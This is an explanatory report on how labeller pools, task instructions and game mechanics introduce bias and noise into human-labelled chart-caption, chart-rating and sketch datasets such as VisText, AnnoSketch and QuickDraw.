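# Bias and Quality Control in Human-Labelled Chart and Sketch Data

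## Chart data, sketch data and the people who label them

Chart and sketch datasets are collections of graphs and hand drawings that developers use to train AI models. A chart model might write a caption for a bar chart, answer a question about it or score its design. A sketch model might name the object in a doodle, find a photograph that matches it or turn it into a finished picture. People supply much of the material. They write the captions, make the drawings, choose between two versions of a chart and check the work of other people and, increasingly, of models.

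A labeller is anyone who writes, marks, rates or checks examples for a dataset. A drawer is someone who makes a sketch for one. Everyone who contributed to a dataset makes up its labeller pool. The pool is often small and often comes from crowd-sourcing, where a website splits a big job into short tasks and offers them to people who have signed up. The target population is the people the finished model should serve. The pool and the target population can differ a lot, and ordinary training does not correct for the difference.

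### Fine-tuning and its two kinds of example

Developers rarely build a chart model from nothing. They take a general model, one that has already gone through a long first training on huge amounts of text and images, and train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the job they have in mind. This second round is fine-tuning. In its plainest version each example has an input $x$, such as a chart, and a recorded output $y$, such as a caption. The training program adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, to make this sum as small as possible:

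$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of output $y$ given input $x$, so a smaller sum means the recorded outputs have become more likely. The formula has no term for the quality of a recorded output, so captions from a careful labeller and a bored one count equally.

A training pair is an input together with the output the model should learn to give. *VisText* (Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2023) contains 12,441 pairs of charts and captions. A program wrote the first sentences of each caption, on the chart type and the axes, and crowd workers wrote the rest. For an area chart of coronavirus cases in Japan, the human-written part describes when the first diagnosis came and between which two months the total grew most. In other chart pairs, the input also includes a question. *ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs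 charts with questions such as which group rose most between two dates, and by how much more than the rest, each with a worked answer. Models generated those questions and answers, along with the 1.5 million synthetic charts. People worked on two smaller subsets, one of 96,643 synthetic charts that they verified and annotated and one of 30,000 real charts from publishers such as the World Bank.

The simplest sketch pair is a drawing and the name of the thing it shows. *How Do Humans Sketch Objects?* (Eitz and colleagues, 2012) collected 20,000 drawings of objects from 250 categories, a set that researchers now call TU-Berlin. *The Sketchy Database* (Sangkloy, Burnell and colleagues) paired drawings with photographs instead. Each worker saw a photo for two seconds, then visual noise for one second, and then drew the object from memory, because the researchers wanted drawings like those people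 make from a mental image rather than tracings. Such pairs can train a system to find or generate a picture from a sketch. Similarly, rough drawings of app screens paired with the code that builds them can train a prototyping tool. *Deep Learning for Free-Hand Sketch* (Xu, Hospedales and colleagues, 2020) lists software prototyping among the newer uses of sketches.

Fine-tuning can also use preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same input and a record of which one a person preferred. A pair gives less information than a caption because it shows only which output the person liked better, not what a good output would look like. The text datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) have this form, with a chosen answer and a discarded one. Developers may use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs, and then tune the main model towards high scores.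 Training the reward model usually involves the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one output is preferred to the other. Developers may also skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, a method called direct preference optimization.

In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) showed ten volunteers 24 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair came from the same data and addressed the same question, and neither had a textbook defect such as a truncated axis. The volunteers rated each chart alone, then saw the two side by side and chose one or declared a tie. For sketches, *SketchingReality* (2026) reports a study in which 23 people compared two images that different systems had made from the same freehand sketch. They chose which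 looked more like a photograph, which was closer to the sketch, and which was the better compromise. The same pair of images can therefore yield a different preference record for each question.

Both of those studies used the choices only to evaluate systems, although the records have the right form for training. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used such choices for training. A model drew two versions of each of 1,333 characters, labellers picked the one that better matched the target style (line width, rounded corners, the bleeding of ink), and the choices became fine-tuning data. The researchers discarded pairs that the labellers found equally good, whereas Bakshi and colleagues kept their ties. Discarding ties removes the record of how often labellers had no preference.

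Labellers are sometimes guided by a model's judgement before they give their own. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this practice for Seed1.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance that handles both text and images. People compared several candidate answers on a five-point scale, guided by an existing reward model's ranking of those answers. Some of the human preferences recorded in such a dataset may therefore reflect agreement with the model's ranking.

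### Labellers supply outputs, drawers supply inputs

People who work on chart data usually supply the output (the caption, answer or score), while people who draw sketches supply the input. A narrow pool of contributors therefore harms the two kinds of data in different ways.

If every caption writer in a pool ignores outliers, the model will tend to write captions that ignore outliers, and everyone who uses it will get them. If everyone asked to draw a "phone" draws a smartphone, the model will do well on smartphones but may fail on landline handsets, and only people who draw handsets will notice. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of QuickDraw, an online game in which a player has 20 seconds to draw a given word while a neural network tries to guess it. The drawings for "phone" fell into several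 groups, including landlines and more than one kind of smartphone.

The order of the work also differs, since a caption writer labels a finished chart, while a QuickDraw player, like the TU-Berlin drawers, gets the label first and then draws. Errors in this kind of sketch data are therefore normally in the drawing. For example, Pera and colleagues mention that players occasionally write out the word instead of drawing the thing. For *Drawings of THINGS*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2026) had 1,314 people draw objects from a list of 1,854, then had 1,557 people in a second study say what the drawings showed, so their dataset holds both the word the drawer received and the words that viewers came up with.

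*VideoSketcher* (2026) is an exception, because its model produces sketches and the drawings in its training data are therefore outputs. Fine-tuning on seven QuickDraw doodles gave flat, imprecise doodles, while fine-tuning on seven professional drawings gave more detailed sketches with a sense of depth. Sometimes the same person supplies the input and judges the output. In *AnnoSketch*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to sketch highlights onto charts in support of a caption. A model then made two annotated versions of each chart, one using the person's sketch and one without it, and the same person chose between them without knowing which was which. For the dataset itself, 200 participants contributed 1,600 such sketches, which are also inputs, since a future system could use these rough marks to work out what somebody wants to emphasise.

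### Subjectivity, noise, pool bias and label error

A subjective task is one on which careful, competent people can disagree without any of them being wrong. Choosing between two sound charts is subjective, and Bakshi and colleagues write that such preferences have "no unique gold label". In one of their comparisons, about share prices, only one of ten volunteers picked the scatter plot over the bar chart. That volunteer gave a minority answer for a sensible reason, which was that the scatter plot left no data out. A label error, by contrast, is a label that is wrong by the task's own stated standard.

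Noise and pool bias describe what happens over many labels. Noise is error that varies at random and tends to cancel when someone averages enough labels. Pool bias is a systematic difference between the pool's judgments and those of the target population, and averaging doesn't remove it. Take ratings of a chart on a scale from 1 to 5. Let $b$ be the gap between the pool's typical rating and the target population's, and let $\sigma$ be the spread of individual ratings within the pool. If $n$ labellers from the pool rate the chart independently, the expected squared distance between their average and the target population's average is

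$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If labels have a bias of half a point and a standard deviation of one point, the mean squared error of the average from three labellers is 0.25 + 0.33 = 0.58. With three hundred labellers, it is about 0.253. Almost all of the remaining error is due to bias, which hiring another three thousand people from the same pool would not reduce.

The spread $\sigma$ reflects both labelling mistakes and real differences of taste, and the formula can't separate them. That is fine if only the average is needed. But if half of the labellers love a chart and half hate it, the average is a middling score that none of them gave.

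A hypothetical line chart of monthly bus trips in a city from 2018 to 2023 can show how the four ideas differ. The line stays near 4 million for two years, drops to 1.2 million in April 2020 and climbs back to 3.6 million by the end. To classify what a chart description contains, Tang and colleagues use four levels that Lundgard and Satyanarayan published in 2022. L1 covers how the chart is built, such as its type and axes. L2 covers statistics, such as the lowest value. L3 covers patterns that a viewer perceives, such as a slow recovery, and L4 covers context from outside the chart. In this example, four people describe the bus chart.

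Anna writes that trips fell to a low of 2.1 million. The chart shows 1.2 million, so this is a label error however the task is interpreted. If a hundred labellers made slips like Anna's, some too high and some too low, their errors would also be noise, and the average would be close to the true value. But if the axis were logarithmic and most labellers read it as linear, their errors would be in the same direction, and averaging would not remove them.

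Most people would lead with the crash, but Ben leaves it out and writes that the line has risen for more than three years without getting back to where it started. His description is true, but he has picked a different trend, which is subjectivity at level L3.

Clare writes that ridership collapsed because a new council cut the evening buses. She may be right, but the chart doesn't show the cause. Her sentence is L4 content, and whether it counts as an error depends on the instructions. It would break the rules in VisText, because Tang and colleagues told their workers not to draw on background knowledge. It might be the most useful of the four captions for a newspaper that wanted its charts put in context.

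David is blind and works from the chart's data table. He starts his caption with what the axes measure and the range they cover, because he wants to know that first. His caption is correct, and a single caption like it is no sign of bias. Bias appears only across the whole pool of labellers. Earlier studies cited by Tang and colleagues found that sighted readers typically prefer the higher levels of content, while blind readers disagree about how useful L1 and L4 are. If many of a captioning tool's users are blind but hardly any of its labellers are, the tool will learn what sighted people like to read, however careful each labeller was. A majority vote would make this worse by discarding David's caption as an outlier.

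In real projects, careless labelling can be hard to distinguish from unusual taste. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty in the Eye of AI*, asked 27 people to pick their favourite of eight drawings of the same network, thousands of times over, to train models on the choices. They then dropped two people because their picks matched the other labellers' less than a quarter of the time. Low agreement could mean that those two clicked carelessly, or that they followed the instructions and had unusual taste. Showing them some of the same networks again would have been more informative, since they should mostly have repeated their picks if they were choosing by taste, but not if they were clicking carelessly.

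### The main datasets

Eight datasets cover most of this topic, from 20-second doodles to scored dashboards. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisJudge-Bench*, had crowd workers rate 3,090 visualizations on six qualities, such as readability and colour, and fine-tuned models on the ratings. QuickDraw comes in two sizes because the public release is a small part of the full collection that Pera and colleagues analysed.

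| Dataset | Size | Who did the work | Information about them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TU-Berlin | 20,000 sketches, 250 categories | Non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk | Strokes of each drawing | *How Do Humans Sketch Objects?*; Mukherjee and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| Sketchy | 75,471 sketches of 12,500 photographed objects, 125 categories | 644 Mechanical Turk workers | Pass in a drawing test; timed strokes | Sangkloy and colleagues |
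| QuickDraw | Full: 2.6 billion sketches, 344 concepts. Public: over 50 million, 345 categories | Players of an online game | Country, inferred from IP address; drawing time | Pera and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| Drawings of THINGS | 28,627 drawings, 1,854 concepts | 1,314 drawers and 1,557 labellers on Prolific | Drawers: age, gender, ethnicity, US state, education, self-rated drawing skill and mental imagery | Mukherjee and colleagues |
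| VisText | 12,441 chart–caption pairs | Prolific workers; a program for L1 text | Pay and average time taken | Tang and colleagues |
| AnnoSketch | 1,600 sketches on 160 chart–caption pairs | 200 CloudResearch participants | Age, gender, English proficiency, eyesight | Oh and colleagues |
| VisJudge-Bench | 3,090 visualizations, three raters each | 603 CloudResearch workers; three expert reviewers | Workers: country, education, profession | Xie and colleagues |
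| ChartNet | 1.5 million synthetic charts, 96,643 human-verified; 30,000 real charts | Mostly models; a team of mainly graduate-level labellers | Level and field of training | Kondic and colleagues |

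## How labellers' judgment enters chart captions, marks and ratings

Chart labellers describe charts, mark the parts that matter, and rate how good a chart is or how it affects them. Each task depends more on the labeller's judgment than the one before. Anyone with the data can check much of a description, but they can't check a highlight in quite the same way, although the labeller often draws it to support someone else's caption. A rating of how trustworthy or attractive a chart looks reports only a reaction, and the main test is whether the same person would react the same way again.

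### Why levels L3 and L4 depend on the person looking

Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) derived the four semantic levels in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* by grouping sentences according to what they conveyed. They collected 2,147 sentences by asking 120 people on the crowd platform Prolific to describe five charts each. Each researcher labelled every sentence independently, and the two then discussed their disagreements. One of the charts, which plotted the share prices of five technology companies, provides an example of each level.

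| Level | Content | Example | What the writer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Construction: chart type, title, axes, colours | The lines show five companies' share prices from 2000 to 2010 | The chart's specification |
| L2 | Statistics: extremes, averages, comparisons | Google has the highest price and Microsoft the lowest | The data |
| L3 | Perceived patterns: trends, exceptions | Prices fluctuate but rise overall, apart from a steep drop in 2008–2009 | A view of the drawn chart, plus common knowledge |
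| L4 | Context: events, causes, expert knowledge | The financial crisis caused the drop | Knowledge of the subject |

Lundgard and Satyanarayan call L1 and L2 "perceiver-independent". Software can write an L1 sentence by filling in a template, and an L2 sentence by calculating from the data table, without anyone looking at the chart. An L3 sentence needs someone to look at the chart, decide that there is a pattern and name it. An L4 sentence also needs some knowledge of the world.

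Another of their charts showed COVID-19 death rates by age group, and four people who described it disagreed about where the rate starts to climb. One put the rise at 40 to 49, one put it at 50, and one singled out people between 60 and over 80. The fourth gave no turning point and called the rise exponential. None of them is clearly wrong, because "where it starts to climb" has no exact definition. If each had named a different age group as having the highest rate, at least three would have been wrong. Two of the four also offered reasons for the rise, such as weaker immunity in old age, which is L4 content because it can't be read from the chart.

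The perceiver in L3 can also be a model. In 2021 Lundgard and Satyanarayan thought L3 was still mostly a job for people, though they allowed that machines might take it over. By 2026 Oh and colleagues could have a Gemini model write the L3 captions for their AnnoSketch study. L3 is still not objective when a model writes it, because the model also has to choose which pattern to describe. If it learned to do so from captions that people wrote, it will tend to share their habits.

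### What blind and sighted readers find useful

Lundgard and Satyanarayan then tested which levels readers want. They recruited 30 blind and 90 sighted people and used 15 charts, five each of bar, line and scatter. For each chart they assembled four descriptions from the first study's sentences, each containing only one level. Readers saw the four in random order, without labels, and ranked them from least to most useful. The researchers deliberately left "useful" undefined. Each blind reader ranked descriptions for all 15 charts and each sighted reader for five, which gave 30 rankings per chart from each group.

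Sighted readers mostly ranked L3 and L4 highest and L1 and L2 lowest. Blind readers ranked L2 and L3 highest and L1 and L4 lowest, though they agreed with each other less. The chart's type, topic and difficulty did not significantly affect either group's rankings.

Blind and sighted readers both like to hear about trends, but they differ over statistics and context, which matters when collecting preference pairs. Suppose a developer shows people two captions for the same chart, one giving the highest and lowest values and the other explaining what caused the trend. Going by these rankings, sighted labellers would usually choose the explanation and blind labellers the values. A reward model trained on the sighted group's choices would push captions towards content that blind readers rank near the bottom.

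Most people ranked L1 last, but blind readers ranked it most useful in 101 of their 450 rankings and sighted readers in 87 of theirs. Readers' comments suggest that L1 is useful alongside other levels, because knowing what the axes measure helps people make sense of the rest. Twelve of the 30 blind readers wrote that the best description would combine several levels. One of them found descriptions with only axes and colours almost useless, while another thought the same details would be great alongside L2 or L3. The ranking task didn't include a combined description, so it probably understates how much readers value L1.

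The two groups also disagreed about context in their comments. Nineteen of the blind readers (63%) wrote that a description should leave out the author's interpretation and background. Only four of the 90 sighted readers (4%) wrote this, while 37 (41%) said the opposite, that the most useful descriptions told a story or drew a conclusion. These figures count people who raised the point in an open-ended answer. More sighted readers might have objected to commentary if asked directly, but probably not enough to close a gap of that size. One blind reader wanted time to interpret the numbers before reading anyone else's analysis. Another wanted the trends in ordinary language: "I want to know how a layperson sees it, not a statistician".

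The blind readers were also older than the sighted readers, and the two groups differed in recruitment and education. The researchers found the blind readers through friends and a call on Twitter, and the sighted readers through Prolific. The most common qualification was a bachelor's degree among the blind readers (60%) and a high school diploma among the sighted readers (42%). Some of the blind readers' preference for plain facts could therefore come from their education, or from whatever led them to volunteer for accessibility research.

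A simpler explanation for much of the result is that the sighted readers could see the chart while they ranked the descriptions, so a sentence telling them which bar was tallest added little. Sighted caption writers also have the chart in front of them, and have to imagine what it would be like not to see it.

### How VisText collected its captions

The people who wrote VisText's captions were all sighted. Tang and colleagues recruited them on Prolific in the United States and the United Kingdom, and accepted only people who reported no vision or colour impairment. Each person described the trends and patterns in five charts, each shown with its program-written L1 text. They read on the opening page that the research aimed to make charts more accessible to blind people, and that the researchers needed to know how sighted readers describe charts. They still had to guess what blind readers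 wanted, but they knew more about their audience than Lundgard and Satyanarayan's writers, who were not told that their work had the same purpose, in case it biased them.

Tang and colleagues broke 230 of the captions into separate statements and assigned each to a level. More than half were L3 and almost all the rest were L2. Two useful comparisons are Lundgard and Satyanarayan's set of sentences and the takeaways that Stokes, Setlur and colleagues collected for *Striking a Balance* (2022). Stokes and colleagues showed 302 people line charts with a title and sometimes one note, took the chart away, and asked for up to three takeaways.

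| Collection | What the researchers counted | Instructions on outside knowledge | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgard and Satyanarayan | 2,147 sentences | No ban | 9.1% | 35.1% | 42.9% | 12.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | 454 statements | Banned | 2.4% | 39.7% | 55.7% | None (2.2% fitted no level) |
| Stokes and colleagues | 736 takeaways | No ban; some charts had L4 notes | 6.5% | 17.9% | 60.6% | 14.9% |

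The units differ, so small gaps in the table mean little. L3 is the most common level in every row, which suggests that sighted people tend to describe trends whatever the set-up. L4 makes up more than a tenth of what people wrote in two of the collections but is absent from VisText, whose instructions ruled it out.

The text around a chart has a similar influence. Stokes and colleagues found that people were about six times as likely to write an L4 takeaway after seeing an L4 note as after an L1 or L2 note. L2 notes also led to more L2 takeaways, though the effect was much smaller, and L1 notes had almost no effect. So the L1 text that VisText's writers saw above their task probably didn't influence them much. The ban on background knowledge surely did, and the sample answers on the instruction page may have too. Much of what looks like labellers' judgment in a caption dataset comes from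 whoever wrote the instructions.

### Did the missing demographics matter?

Tang and colleagues didn't record anything else about their writers, such as age or education, because they didn't expect it to affect the captions. Without those records, nobody can test this assumption on VisText itself. Outside evidence gives the assumption some support, but not enough to justify it.

*Baseline Exposure to Common Data Visualization Types Among the U.S. Adult Population* (Rice, du Toit and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2024 survey of a representative sample of 1,168 American adults. Respondents saw small, named pictures of 16 chart types and were asked whether they had seen a chart like each one. The vast majority had seen bar, line, pie and grouped bar charts. VisText contains only single-series bar, line and area charts, and about three quarters of them are bar or line charts. Unfamiliarity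 is therefore a weak reason to expect one group's VisText captions to differ from another's. It would be a much stronger reason in a dataset with a wider range of charts, because many of the less common types were new to a large part of the sample. People with more education had seen more types, and older people had seen fewer.

However, two people who have both seen many line charts can still read one differently. Rice and colleagues cite earlier research in which Americans' accuracy in interpreting line charts and two kinds of stacked bar chart varied with their level of education. If the same is true of VisText's writers, education would affect how many label errors their captions contain. Neither study examined whether it would also affect which of several true trends they choose to mention.

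The assumption looks weakest beside the earlier paper that VisText builds on, which Satyanarayan also co-wrote and which found a large difference between blind and sighted readers. The VisText team admitted only sighted writers, and so held constant the one characteristic they had strong evidence about. That was a reasonable way to get descriptions of what a chart looks like, but it meant that the people named on the opening page as beneficiaries had no part in writing the captions.

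Tang and colleagues made two provisions for readers who want different things, one of which was to have a program write the L1 text. Earlier research had found that crowd workers describe a chart's structure in too little detail for blind readers, even when they have guidelines. A template names the axes every time, regardless of who the labellers are, so it removes this problem for L1.

The other was to train models that can produce text at chosen levels. During training, each chart is used twice in every pass through the data. Once, the input starts with a short text prefix for L1, and the output is the program's text. The other time, the prefix stands for L2 and L3 together, and the output is the crowd worker's text. Afterwards, a user can ask for the chart's construction, its statistics and trends, or both.

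The prefixes deal well with the disagreement over L1 but less well with L2, because one prefix covers both L2 and L3, so a reader can't ask for the statistics without the trends. L4 is missing, which would suit most of the blind readers in the 2021 study but disappoint many of the sighted ones. A prefix also changes only the kind of sentence the model writes, so the trends it describes are still the sort that sighted people from two countries noticed.

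The standard scores for captioning models make improvement harder because they compare a model's caption with a single reference caption and treat that reference as the truth. Ben's caption, which described the slow overall rise in the bus chart and left out the crash, was true but would score badly against a reference about the crash. Tang and colleagues had this problem with one of their models. Adding prefixes raised its translation error rate, which measures how much editing the output needs to match the reference, from 67 to 82. Its score on another common measure, BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, rose slightly. They also read a sample of captions from a related model with prefixes and judged them natural and often rich in content, though only about half of the statements were accurate.

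### Marking what matters

People marking charts for AnnoSketch had limited freedom, because their marks had to support a caption that already set out what mattered. Oh and colleagues collected ten people's sketches for each of 160 chart–caption pairs. The charts were all complex, with several series or many bars, and the captions were all L3. According to one caption, graduates in engineering and business mostly find work in their own field, while those in natural sciences and the arts more often study further or work elsewhere. Someone asked to support that caption could circle the first group's employment bars, the second group's further-study bars, or both, and might also write in a percentage.

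Even with a caption to follow, people differed in what they drew. About half of the sketches (52.2%) covered everything in the caption, 43.4% covered part of it, and the rest covered none. Nearly a third (32.7%) added something the caption didn't mention, almost always a detail visible in the chart, such as an exact value or another category, rather than outside knowledge. Three AI models assigned these labels by majority vote, with the help of the drawers' own explanations. One of the researchers labelled 160 of the sketches by hand and matched the models on 92.5% of them for caption coverage but 83.8% for additions, so the figure for additions is less reliable.

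The marks can also be hard to interpret. Nearly every closed shape highlighted something, but a line might trace a trend, show a threshold, join two points or underline a name. A crown over the tallest bar drew attention to it and also meant "first place". A system that learned from the strokes alone would have to guess these meanings, so the dataset also stores what each person meant to convey and what they thought their drawing failed to show.

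The drawers were aged 20 to 73, and all were proficient in English and had normal or corrected vision, so AnnoSketch, like VisText, records what sighted people would point to.

Before building the dataset, Oh and colleagues tested whether such sketches help by having 60 people compare annotated charts made with and without them. The charts were simple or complex, and the captions were L2 or L3. For complex charts with L3 captions, people preferred the version with the sketch in 79 of 120 comparisons (65.8%). They preferred it in 40.0% of comparisons for simple charts with L2 captions, 46.7% for simple charts with L3 captions and 50.0% for complex charts with L2 captions, none of which differed significantly from chance.

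The helpfulness ratings suggest why. On a seven-point scale, versions with sketches averaged between about 5.4 and 5.8 in all four conditions. Versions without sketches scored about as well in three conditions but averaged 4.56 for complex charts with L3 captions. Without a sketch, the model could identify what to highlight in a simple chart with a caption about its highest bar. It did worse when the caption described a broad pattern across many marks. In those cases, a sketch helped by indicating the relevant area.

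The 65.8% is hard to interpret because each person judged outputs made from their own sketch. Many could presumably tell which version had used it, since the output visibly followed the sketch in most cases, and they may simply have liked seeing their own idea carried out. That alone wouldn't explain why they didn't also prefer the sketch version for simple charts. However, a complex chart with an L3 caption can be marked up in many sensible ways, so a model working alone is more likely to miss the one a particular person had in mind. The sketch may therefore have helped the model match what that person wanted without making the result any clearer to other readers. Three people worked on each set of charts, so Oh and colleagues could have checked this by showing each person the versions made from the other two people's sketches.

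The difference matters for training data, though hardly for a personal drawing tool, which only has to please the person sketching. If the benefit goes mainly to the person who drew the sketch, a model trained on 200 people's marks will learn what those people emphasize without necessarily making charts easier for others to read.

### Rating a chart's effect on people

VisJudge-Bench, described earlier, collects ratings of a chart's quality, while *Chart-to-Experience* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collects ratings of its effect on viewers. Its 36 charts cover house prices, COVID-19 and global warming, and range from plain scientific plots to illustrated infographics. Each of 216 people recruited on Prolific rated six charts from 1 to 7 on seven factors: memorability, interest, trustworthiness, empathy, aesthetic pleasure, intuitiveness and comfort. Every chart received 36 scores per factor,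 except when raters ticked a box to say there was too little information to answer. Raters did this 117 times for empathy, more than for any other factor, and nine times for memorability.

The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation for each factor and topic of between 1.63 and 2.20 on a seven-point scale. Each standard deviation pools ratings of twelve charts, so some of the spread comes from real differences between the charts. If individual ratings of one chart had a standard deviation of 1.9, the average from 36 raters would have a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. That is precise enough to separate a liked chart from a disliked one, but not two middling ones.

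The raters' average age was 26.4, and 58.8% of them were male. Kim and colleagues suggest that education, political views and skill with charts may affect the ratings, and leave the question to future work.

They also asked AI models to predict the scores, and the models' answers were much more uniform than the people's. When asked which of two charts people would rate higher, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, agreed with the average of this young, mostly male pool about 70% of the time. A model that perfectly predicted older readers' tastes could therefore have been marked wrong on some pairs.

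### How far taste depends on who is rating

Repeat ratings help to distinguish differences of taste from careless answers. Harrison, Reinecke and Chang (2015) collected them for *Infographic Aesthetics*. They showed 1,278 volunteers infographics for half a second each and asked them to rate the appeal of each one on a nine-point scale. Each volunteer rated 30 of the 330 infographics, took a short break and rated the same 30 again. More than three quarters of the second ratings were within one point of the first, and only 7.9% were more than two points away.

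Different people disagreed strongly about the same infographic. On average, the highest and lowest ratings for an infographic were 7.07 points apart, out of a possible eight. This range exaggerates the disagreement, because each infographic had well over a hundred raters and one very high and one very low rating were enough to produce it. The standard deviation is a better measure, and it was 2.46 even for the infographic with the highest average rating, 6.69. Since people's repeat ratings were steady, this means that most of the disagreement came from differences in taste.

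Taste varied partly with demographics. Harrison and colleagues computed how colourful and visually complex each infographic was, and tested whether the appeal of these qualities differed between groups. Women liked colourful infographics more than men did and complex ones less. Older people liked complexity less than younger people did, and more educated people liked very colourful or complex designs somewhat less. Adding the volunteers' country to the analysis didn't improve it, but most of the 71 countries had too few participants to reveal any difference.

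These effects are real but small. Women gave the top-rated infographic, which is very colourful, an average of 6.89, and men gave it 6.19. Harrison and colleagues' volunteers were 77.5% women. With the Chart-to-Experience pool's mix of men and women, the infographic's average would have dropped by about a quarter of a point, which is less than the random error of an average from 36 raters. The paper describes the overall effect of colour as slightly positive but prints a negative coefficient for it. It also attributes 34% of the variation in ratings to colour and complexity, but that figure comes from a model that also included the identity of each rater and each infographic. Demographics must account for only part of the 34%, and perhaps a small part.

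A half-second glance is also an unusual way to view a graphic. In *Data is Personal*, Peck, Ayuso and El-Etr (2019) gave people time to look and talk. They interviewed 42 adults in rural Pennsylvania about ten graphics, and one of the two infographics divided people more than anything else in the set. People who liked it tended to call infographics clear, simple and attractive. Those who disliked it gave many different reasons and often struggled to explain themselves. One participant attributed the difficulty to being older, saying "My mind has to study it harder". The researchers suggest that comfort with statistics, gained through formal education, may also play a part. There were too few interviews to establish either effect, but the age explanation is consistent with what Harrison and colleagues found, and the participants were people who rarely take part in visualization studies.

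Colour may matter less than other features once people read a chart for its content. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between infographics about unemployment whose features varied independently. The comparison given for the number accounted for 58.5% of the variation in preference, the type of graphic for 29.2% and colour for 12.3%. Leaving out any comparison cut an infographic's chance of being chosen by 41.6 percentage points, while switching between red and blue changed it by about one point. The experiment used only those two colours, in a sober newspaper layout, so a garish palette might have mattered more.

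The best evidence on differences between countries doesn't involve charts. Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, collected 401,403 ratings of rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours and musical sounds from 4,835 people in ten countries. Countries mostly agreed about shapes. The correlation between two countries' preferences averaged 0.84 for rectangles and 0.77 for curves. Squares did well everywhere, but Japanese participants liked straight lines, which were the least popular kind of line in France.

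People in different countries agreed on which colours they liked (a correlation of 0.84), and nearly everywhere they preferred bluish pairs. They agreed much less about how far apart two hues should be (0.46). The lower correlation may overstate the cultural difference, because Lee and colleagues found that where countries disagreed, people within each country also tended to answer less consistently.

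These results are weak grounds for predicting how people in different countries would rate charts. A straight line in a chart means steady growth or decline, and a viewer may like or dislike it for that reason. Colours in a chart also distinguish data, so two neighbouring shades of blue might look pleasing together but be a poor choice for two lines that readers need to tell apart. To find out whether raters in Japan and France would score the same line chart differently, someone would have to show it to enough people in both countries. Harrison and colleagues used suitable material but had too few participants in most countries. Lee and colleagues had enough participants but did not show them charts.

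## How drawers' country, skill and working conditions shape sketch data

It is easier to compare countries using sketches than using charts, because people around the world have drawn from the same list of things under the same rules in QuickDraw. But those rules affect how the drawings look and which ones are kept, and the players are far from a representative sample of the world's population.

### From prompt to saved drawing

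In each round of QuickDraw, players draw a word that the program picks at random from a list of about 345. In 2017 the game was available only in English, according to *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* (Jana and Lovejoy, 2017), the Google post that announced the drawings' public release. Players therefore needed enough English to understand the prompt, as well as a device, an internet connection and some free time. For example, a player in Thailand who didn't know the word "asparagus" could not contribute a drawing of it, but could still draw words they knew, such as "cat".

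The player then has 20 seconds to draw. The best evidence on the effect of a short limit comes from *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023), which randomly gave 5,563 people a limit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per drawing and showed everyone a photo of each object along with its name. Shorter limits produced sparser drawings, and both people and computer vision models gave those drawings a wider range of labels. Because the limits were assigned at random, differences in drawing skill are unlikely to explain these results.

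QuickDraw players usually take much less than 20 seconds because the round ends as soon as the neural network guesses the word. The median in the collection Pera and colleagues studied was 9.6 seconds, close to the second-shortest limit in SEVA. A reporter for Fortune (2016) found that the network guessed "power outlet" before the doodle was finished. People tend to draw outlines before details, as Xu and colleagues mention, so an early stop mostly removes details. Pera and colleagues warn that the missing parts may include features that differ between cultures.

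Google stores each *Quick, Draw!* drawing with its prompt and a country, which it infers from the player's IP address. A Brazilian student living in Toronto therefore counts as Canadian. The public release also contains the time of each drawing and whether the game recognised it, according to the *Dataset Card for Quick, Draw!* on Hugging Face, a dataset-hosting site.

### What the recogniser keeps

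The 2.6 billion sketches in the full collection are all ones that the network recognised. The public release includes failures too, so its users can decide whether to drop them. Dropping them changes the mix of styles if the network recognises some styles more easily than others. Suppose a share $s$ of players draw an object in the common style and the rest draw it in a rarer one, and the network recognises the two styles at rates $a$ and $b$. The common style's share of the surviving drawings is

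$$s' = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

If 80% of players use the common style, and the network recognises 90% of their drawings but only 60% of the others, the rarer style makes up 20% of the drawings but only 14% of the dataset.

This effect can compound because the network learned from earlier players' drawings. If Google retrains it on drawings that an older version recognised, the rarer style makes up less of the new training data, and the new version may recognise it even less often. Players can also adapt. After a round, Google's game shows them existing drawings that the network classed as similar to theirs, along with examples of the word they failed to convey, so someone whose boot wasn't recognised can learn to draw a more conventional shoe next time.

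Neither Google nor Pera and colleagues report how strong this feedback is. The public release includes timestamps and failures, so a researcher could test for it roughly by sorting drawings of one object by style and checking whether the rarer styles became less common, or failed more often, over time.

Power outlets show that recognition can differ between countries. Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness GAN*, took QuickDraw's outlets from Great Britain and Canada and trained a classifier to predict whether the game had recognised each one. Recognised British drawings tended to show a single square socket with three holes, and Canadian ones a double socket with flat slots, as on real walls in the two countries. The researchers then computed a false-negative rate for each country $c$:

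$$\text{FNR}_c = P(\text{classifier rejects} \mid \text{game recognised},\ \text{country } c)$$

If a drawing counts as good when the game recognised it, the classifier rejected 7.2% of good British drawings and 1.9% of good Canadian ones, so it was almost four times as likely to reject a good British drawing.

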